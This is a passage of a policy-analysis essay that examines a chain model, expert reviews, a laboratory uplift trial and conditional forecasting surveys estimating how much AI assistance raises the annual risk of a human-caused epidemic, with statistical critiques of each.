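The 90% credible interval for the annual probability runs from 0.02% to 1.4% in the baseline and from 0.15% to 12.75% in the scenario. The top of each range is at least 70 times the bottom. Righetti attributes most of the baseline uncertainty to how often PhD biologists become radicalised and to the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic.

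Most of the uncertainty in the two intervals concerns quantities that are the same in both cases, such as the number of actors, so their overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference. To find the range for the increase, a modeller would use the same random draws for the baseline and the scenario, then subtract the baseline result from the scenario result in each run. The report's conclusion gives an increase of about 1 percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10.

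Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Multiplying probability by deaths does not give these figures, since 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. This seems to be because Righetti reports medians, the middle results of the simulation. The range for deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that range (one in which the logarithm follows a bell curve) has a mean of about 2.7 million but a median of 1 million.

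An official weighing costs and benefits normally needs the mean, which gives full weight to rare but very large outcomes. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their medians and ranges imply means of about 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 58,000 in the scenario, around four times the published figures. The same adjustment raises the annual probabilities to about 0.35% and 2.6%. These rough calculations depend on the upper ends of ranges that Righetti set largely by judgement.

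A second scenario adds AI help with identifying new pathogens. Righetti raises escalation from 20% to 30% and the deaths in an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. The annual probability rises to only 1.3%, less than the change in escalation would suggest, but deaths rise to 52,000 a year. Almost all of that increase comes from assuming deadlier epidemics, and no uplift trial could provide evidence for that assumption.

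Righetti also converts deaths into money. At $8.75 million per life, a figure based on US government guidance, 12,000 additional deaths a year amount to an annual loss of about $105 billion. An appendix marks a different source as preferred, and its value of $3 million per life would give $36 billion.

The report compares the scenario with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's definition describes the size of a harm, while 12,000 deaths is an average over many possible years. The model produces no epidemic in about 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year the deaths would far exceed OpenAI's minimum. Righetti concludes that the scenario would justify specific safeguards, but that officials should weigh the risk against other threats to public health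 and not overreact.

### The review by experts and superforecasters

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts who had taken different positions in their published work, while the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. Righetti advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task. They read a draft of the report, gave a low and a high estimate for every parameter, saw the result the model calculated from their estimates, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from that result. Afterwards they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own.

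The table compares the results. Ranges are in brackets, and the ratios divide one median by another.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual probability, scenario | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Ratio | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
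| Deaths a year, scenario | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |
| Ratio | 7 | 4 | 1.4 |

Righetti describes the experts' medians as similar, which is fair for the levels of risk, given how wide the ranges are. The medians are much less consistent with Righetti's estimates on the effect of AI, which the conversion is meant to measure. They imply that the scenario multiplies the probability by 3 and deaths by only 1.4, compared with 7 for both in Righetti's estimates. If one or two of the six experts changed their minds, the experts' ratios could change considerably, and a ratio of two medians need not match what any individual expert believed.

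The reviewers were also not independent, since they had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates, which probably pulled their answers closer to the report's. Righetti acknowledges this and treats the review as a complement to the larger survey, whose respondents had not seen the estimates.

Combining the ranges by taking medians hides some of the disagreement. Suppose three reviewers give ranges of 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%. The median of the low estimates is 0.1% and the median of the high estimates is 1%, so the group appears to agree on 0.1–1%, although the answers run from 0.01% to 10%. Something similar happened in the review, where some participants' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

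Several reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite. The radicalisation parameter gives biologists with doctorates three-quarters of the baseline risk. Both groups also thought that the chance of escalation should differ between types of actor, while Righetti uses 20% for all of them. One reviewer could not separate operational from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined", and another objected that someone good at the science might be terrible at keeping it secret.

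### What the Active Site trial adds

When Righetti wrote the report, no public study had measured how well novices perform in the laboratory. The Active Site trial has since measured this, and its result is directly relevant to the laboratory parameter.

The trial is evidence that the AI systems of mid-2025 had not reached Righetti's threshold. About 5% of participants with AI succeeded at the core tasks, compared with 7% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, which excludes a gain of 10 points. The task in Righetti's hypothetical trial is also harder, because participants would work from scratch on a more difficult virus and buy their own supplies. They would have three months instead of eight weeks, but the extra time seems unlikely to turn a 5% success rate on the easier task into 11% on the harder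 one.

The 6.6% success rate without AI is less informative about the baseline. It is above Righetti's whole range for science graduates (0.1–4%), and entering it in the model would raise the baseline from 0.16% to 0.34%. But the trial's task was easier, so we would expect a higher rate, and the result does not show that 1% is too low. It does make the lowest values in the range harder to defend, since the participants were mostly undergraduates and several succeeded within eight weeks.

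A modeller could instead keep Righetti's 1% and use the Bayesian estimate of relative uplift for the core tasks, 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Applying this estimate to science graduates alone raises the annual probability from 0.162% to 0.172%, with a range of 0.15% to 0.20%. The top of the range is only about a quarter higher than the baseline, because science graduates account for less than a fifth of the baseline risk.

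The trial tested novices, so it provides no evidence about biologists with doctorates, who contribute most to the baseline risk. If AI doubled this group's laboratory success, as Righetti assumes in the scenario, and did nothing for anyone else, the annual probability would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%. That is a larger increase than the most favourable reading of the Active Site result would produce.

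## Forecasts conditional on future study results

Righetti's reviewers had to estimate six parameters for three types of actor. In a conditional forecast, each respondent instead gives two probabilities of a major outbreak, one as things stand and one assuming that a study produces a given result. The ratio of the two can then replace the ratio of chain totals with and without AI, so respondents don't have to estimate stage probabilities.

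This avoids a known weakness of chains. Righetti warned the reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people who estimate a chain stage by stage get a total that is too low because they overlook the dependence between stages or hesitate to give any stage an extreme probability. If each of five stages really has an 80% chance and a cautious forecaster gives each 60%, the total is 8% instead of 33%.

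The drawback of a conditional forecast is that it doesn't show how the forecaster reached it. Two people who both answer 1% may disagree about every stage, and neither has an obvious way to revise the answer when a new study measures one stage.

### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two surveys of this kind on biological risk. In the first, Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Respondents then answered the same question under thirteen different assumptions about what tests in the first quarter of 2026 had shown AI systems could do.

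The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The median forecast was 1.25%, assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This is slightly lower than the figure for the virology test, which is odd. If half of non-experts could make the virus, AI would already have removed a barrier that a high test score only suggests it might lower. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but the experts do not seem to have distinguished much between evidence of knowledge and evidence of practical ability.

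Williams and colleagues also asked how two measures would change the forecast, keeping the assumption about influenza. Developers would have to keep their most advanced models private and block attempts to bypass the models' safeguards, and sellers of synthetic DNA would be legally required to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

That removes about 90% of the increase, but the comparison slightly overstates the safeguards' effect. Screening would also stop some attackers who do not use AI, so 0.4% should be compared with the baseline with screening, which is presumably below 0.3%. If screening lowered the baseline to 0.2%, AI would still double the risk. The 0.4% also reflects both measures together, so a company cannot use it to estimate the effect of its own safeguards.

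### A coherence test

One person's conditional forecasts have to average to the same person's overall forecast. If q is the probability that the study produces the stated result, then

P(outbreak) = q × P(outbreak, given the result) + (1 − q) × P(outbreak, given any other result)

The rule limits what a forecaster can consistently believe. The table applies it to an expert whose forecast is 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the best team of virologists.

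| Chance that AI matches the team by early 2026 | Implied risk if it does not | Risk with the capability ÷ risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24% | 6.3 |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 |
| 15% | 0.09% | 17 |
| 20% | 0% | No finite value |
| 25% | Below 0%, which is impossible | – |

Anyone who gave the condition more than a 20% chance was therefore contradicting themselves. The experts did well on this test, because most of them expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040 and so must have thought they were unlikely to arrive in early 2026.

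The last column matters for using the survey in a risk model because the 0.3% baseline already includes some chance that AI will acquire the capability. Dividing the published medians, 1.5% by 0.3%, gives a fivefold difference, which understates the contrast between AI having the capability and not having it. For an expert who gave those two forecasts and a 10% chance of the condition, the difference is ninefold.

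### A condition that AI had already met

The median respondent had not expected AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but a follow-up study by Williams and colleagues, which compared AI systems with the teams, found that AI had already crossed that threshold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team in April 2025, and AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

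Once a condition is true, q is 1 and the overall forecast should equal the conditional one. Taken literally, the conditional forecasts imply that the median expert's risk estimate for 2028 should have risen to 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed 77 people later in 2025, at least four months after o3's result, their median was again 0.3%. The second survey's definition covered slightly more outcomes than the first's, so the change in definition can't explain the low figure.

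The panels were different, and some respondents may not have known about the result or may have distrusted it. A more interesting explanation is that the experts had assumed the result would come with broader advances in AI. Someone who expects AI to match top virologists in the 2030s would take a match by early 2026 to mean that AI had advanced much faster than expected in every respect, including the practical help it can give. In fact, AI reached the test score without most of those other advances. Conditional forecasts are probably least reliable for results that respondents consider very unlikely, and those are the results officials most want forecasts for.

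### Predicting the Active Site trial

The second survey based its questions on a study already under way, the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes how 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the trial's results before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts of success at all three core tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the medians and may not match what any one respondent believed.

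| Group | Without AI | With AI | Implied gain | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups of forecasters. Most respondents overestimated how well novices in both trial groups would do, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, overestimated it most. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial using assumed success rates that were further off than the median respondent's forecasts.

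Parry and colleagues rank the superforecasters first and the virologists last, but are rightly cautious about this order. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When they repeatedly redrew the sample at random, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. This is some evidence for the ranking, but with only 17 virologists, the order could still be due to chance.

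Which group was most accurate also depends on the quantity forecast. The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, but the virologists came closest on relative uplift, because they expected AI to raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.3. The ratio is usually what matters in a chain model, so a modeller would have done better using the virologists' ratio than the superforecasters'.

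The trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio includes all three implied ratios in the table, but its interval for the difference excludes all three implied gains. So the respondents were clearly wrong about how many additional novices would succeed, but may have been right about the relative uplift.

### How the results changed estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Before the results, the median answer was 0.3%, the same as the 2025 survey's figure. But respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

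Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Raising the estimate could be reasonable for someone who had thought that almost no novice could complete the tasks using only the internet, and then learned that about one in fifteen could.

The fall is small enough to depend on which respondents are included. A footnote to the post refers to a median of 0.2% for all 77 respondents in the first round, while the main text gives 0.3%. This difference is as large as the fall itself, so the fall is weak evidence of a real change.

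The 15 respondents who had predicted the trial best gave lower estimates of outbreak risk, with a median of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. Their accuracy may not reflect a better understanding of the subject. The trial surprised nearly everyone in the same direction, so people who tend to give low probabilities would have scored well on it, and they would also have given low probabilities for an outbreak. Parry and colleagues describe their choice of the top 20% as the cut-off as arbitrary.

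Respondents also agreed more closely with each other in the second round. By then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of this agreement may be conformity.

### From trial success to outbreak risk

Respondents then imagined a 2026 repeat of the trial with the same tasks and number of participants but newer models. The table gives their median risk estimate for each of three possible results and compares these estimates with a straight line.

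| Success rate with AI in the repeat | Median outbreak risk | 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Respondents were told to assume that 5% of the control group succeeded. Their forecast risk of an outbreak rose by a factor of 2.3 if AI raised the success rate fivefold, to 25%, and by a factor of 4.3 if AI raised it tenfold, to 50%.

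The risk may rise less than proportionally because the respondents treated the risk from novices as proportional to novices' success, then added a fixed risk from other causes. Along the straight line, each additional percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and about 0.2 percentage points remain even if no novice succeeds. Subtracting that fixed part leaves a risk that rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, exactly fivefold, and then to 1.1%. With only three medians to fit, other explanations would work too.

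Some causes clearly belong in the fixed part. The survey includes accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and better training for novices does not make leaks from research laboratories more frequent. It also includes attacks by governments and by people who already have the skills, such as the biologists with doctorates who account for most of Righetti's baseline.

In their other answers, most respondents considered success in the trial a strong guide to whether novices could make influenza virus over several months. After seeing the results, they lowered their forecasts of that ability much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. So they thought the trial was informative about laboratory skill, but that laboratory skill was only weakly related to the chance of an outbreak. That fits Righetti's point that other bottlenecks limit the effect of any one parameter.

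Respondents may also have expected companies and governments to react to the trial result by tightening safeguards. If a trial in 2026 found that a quarter of novices could do the work, they would have more than a year to do so before 2028. A forecast conditional on the trial result includes that reaction unless the question rules it out. Righetti's scenario rules it out because it is meant to help officials decide whether new safeguards are worth having. An official who used the 0.7% for the same purpose might conclude that no new safeguards were necessary, even though respondents may have reached that figure by assuming that somebody would introduce them.

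### Whether the second survey's forecasts add up

The medians from the second survey do less well on the coherence test. Before the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025, and presumably at least as many in a repeat with better models. The overall forecast should then have been close to 0.7%, the forecast for a 25% success rate, but it was 0.3%.

After the results, respondents expected a success rate of 7% in a 2026 repeat. The straight line gives a risk of 0.34% at that rate, but their overall median forecast was 0.2%, lower than the median for any of the three imagined results.

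Medians from a group don't have to average the way one person's forecasts do, but this explains less of the gap than it might seem to. If each respondent thinks that success rates above 5% bring at least as much risk as a rate of 5%, each one's overall forecast has to be at least as high as their forecast for the 5% result. The median overall forecast then has to be at least as high as the median forecast for that result. Rounding, the twelve people who dropped out and the chance of a result below 5% could each explain some of the gap.

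Respondents also reacted less to a real result than their conditional forecasts imply. On the straight line, a fall in the expected success rate from 27% to 5% should cut the risk from 0.74% to 0.3%, a drop of about 60%. The actual drop was a third, and nearly half of the respondents did not change their answer. Perhaps they thought a trial of 2025 models had little bearing on 2028. But people may also exaggerate how much a hypothetical study would change their minds, in which case the 0.7% and 1.3% are too high.

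Researchers running a survey can fix this problem with little extra effort. They can ask each respondent for the probability of every possible result and the risk given each one, then point out any inconsistency so that the respondent can correct it.

### What else a result can signal

A conditional forecast describes what we should believe after seeing a result, not what the measured effect causes, and the two can differ widely. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of advancing quickly and an 80% chance of advancing slowly. Outbreak risk is 1% in the fast case and 0.2% in the slow case. The difference comes entirely from AI's help with planning, and its help in the laboratory doesn't affect the risk. A trial finds large laboratory uplift 80% of the time in the fast case and 10% of the time in the slow case.

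A trial that finds large uplift raises the probability of fast progress from 20% to 67%, and the forecast risk to 0.73%. A trial that does not find it lowers the forecast risk to 0.24%. A perfectly rational forecaster would therefore report about three times as much risk if the trial finds large uplift as if it does not, even though laboratory uplift has no effect on risk in this example.

An official deciding how worried to be can use the 0.73% figure without adjustment. The figure would badly mislead a developer deciding whether to block laboratory questions, because blocking them would prevent nothing. A modeller who multiplied a threefold rise of this kind by separate estimates of uplift in planning or in the number of attempts would count those effects twice, since the forecast already includes them.

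The respondents' mistake about the trial is also a reason to put more trust in forecasts conditional on studies closer to the outcome, which generally leave respondents less to guess. To forecast an outbreak from a virology test score, an expert has to guess how far the score will translate into laboratory success. The Active Site trial showed that most people guessed too high, so the 1.5% in the 2025 survey probably contains that error. The 0.7% in the second survey does not, because the question states the laboratory result.

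A record of outcomes cannot show whether the forecast levels of risk are right. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting of such extreme outcomes as a field with slow feedback on accuracy. If the true risk stayed constant, it would take almost 250 years without an outbreak for the evidence to favour a risk of 0.3% a year over 1.5% by twenty to one. Trial results arrive much sooner, and the METR article calls predictions registered in advance a very useful reference point for interpreting them. But accurate forecasts of trial results are little evidence that a forecaster can estimate how those results affect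 the risk of an outbreak.

### Comparing the outcomes

The surveys and Righetti's model define the outbreak differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Source | What counts | Baseline | Assumed result | Risk given the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | AI matches top virology team | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | The same | 0.3% | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 1.25% |
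| Parry and colleagues | Any human cause, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 0.3% | 25% succeed at core tasks with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Deliberate, up to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 11% make a virus with AI, 1% without, and AI helps write satisfactory plans | 1.05% |

The difference in the number of deaths matters less than it appears to. Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic starts at 100,000, so about 95% of the epidemics in the model would also pass the surveys' threshold. The damage threshold probably also adds little. Righetti estimates economic losses of roughly $570,000 per death in a pandemic, so $1 trillion in damage corresponds to about 1.75 million deaths.

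The causes of a pandemic matter more. Comparing the model with the 2025 survey, Righetti suggests that accidents explain part of the gap between 0.15% and 0.3%. Covid-19's uncertain origin makes this plausible. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2024), more than 50 superforecasters gave a 74% probability that the pandemic had a natural origin, which leaves at most 26% for a human cause. If Covid-19 were the only candidate in the past century, that would imply up to 0.26 human-caused pandemics in 100 years, or 0.26% a year. Accidents could then account for most of the surveys' baseline, and the risk of a deliberate attack would be well below 0.3%.

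If half of the 0.3% comes from accidents that AI doesn't affect, a rise to 0.7% means that deliberate risk rises from 0.15% to 0.55%, a factor of 3.7. A modeller who applied the published ratio of 2.3 to a baseline of deliberate attacks only, such as Righetti's, would then understate the increase respondents had in mind.

The forecasts also assume different study results. On the straight line, a ten-point gain in the success rate in a repeat of the Active Site trial adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. In Righetti's scenario, a ten-point gain comes with an increase of about 0.9 percentage points, and Righetti reads the closest question in the 2025 survey as a rise from 0.3% to about 2%. Much of this difference is reasonable, because the task in Righetti's hypothetical trial is harder and the gain would multiply the success rate by eleven. The same gain in a repeat of the Active Site trial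 would only triple a success rate of 5%.

### Forecasts for repeats of the trial

After seeing the 2025 results, respondents predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030. The 0.7% risk forecast is conditional on a 25% success rate, which most respondents therefore thought unlikely even in 2030.

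The narrow range for 2026 shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how close a real result would be to their forecast. In a group of 77, a success rate between 6% and 7.5% requires exactly five successes. Even if the true rate were 7%, a trial of that size would produce five successes only about 18% of the time. It would produce nine or more, a rate above the forecast for 2030, about 9% of the time. One repeat of the same size could rule out a success rate of 25%, but it would provide little evidence about whether the forecast for 2026 or the one for 2030 was closer to the truth.

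Some evidence suggests that 7% is too low. The same kinds of respondents predicted that AI would not match top virologists until after 2030, shortly before it did. Parry and colleagues note that test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of the transcripts also suggests that better advice alone could have roughly doubled success at cloning, one of the three core tasks. However, the only one of the respondents' forecasts of laboratory success that has been tested was far too high.

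The value of repeating the trial depends on how uncertain the result is. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, tests a way to choose forecasting questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answers would change a forecast of a more distant outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI. A simplified version works for the trial. If there is a 5% chance that a repeat finds a 25% success rate and a 95% chance that it finds 5%, the overall risk is 0.32% and the result would change it by an average of 0.04 percentage points. If the chance of the higher result is 25%, the average change is 0.15 points. People who see a 25% chance that newer models have overcome the problems of 2025 should therefore value a repeat about four times as much as people who see a 5% chance.

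The 2026 forecast can be scored only if someone repeats the trial as the question specifies, with the same design, tasks and sample size. A trial with a harder virus or trained biologists might be more useful for a risk model, but it would not test that forecast. The METR article says the first trial helped settle a major disagreement about how well novices do without AI. It says a later finding, such as a gain of 15 percentage points, would now be easier to interpret. On the straight line, a gain of that size, from 5% to 20%, would double the forecast risk from 0.3% to 0.6%.
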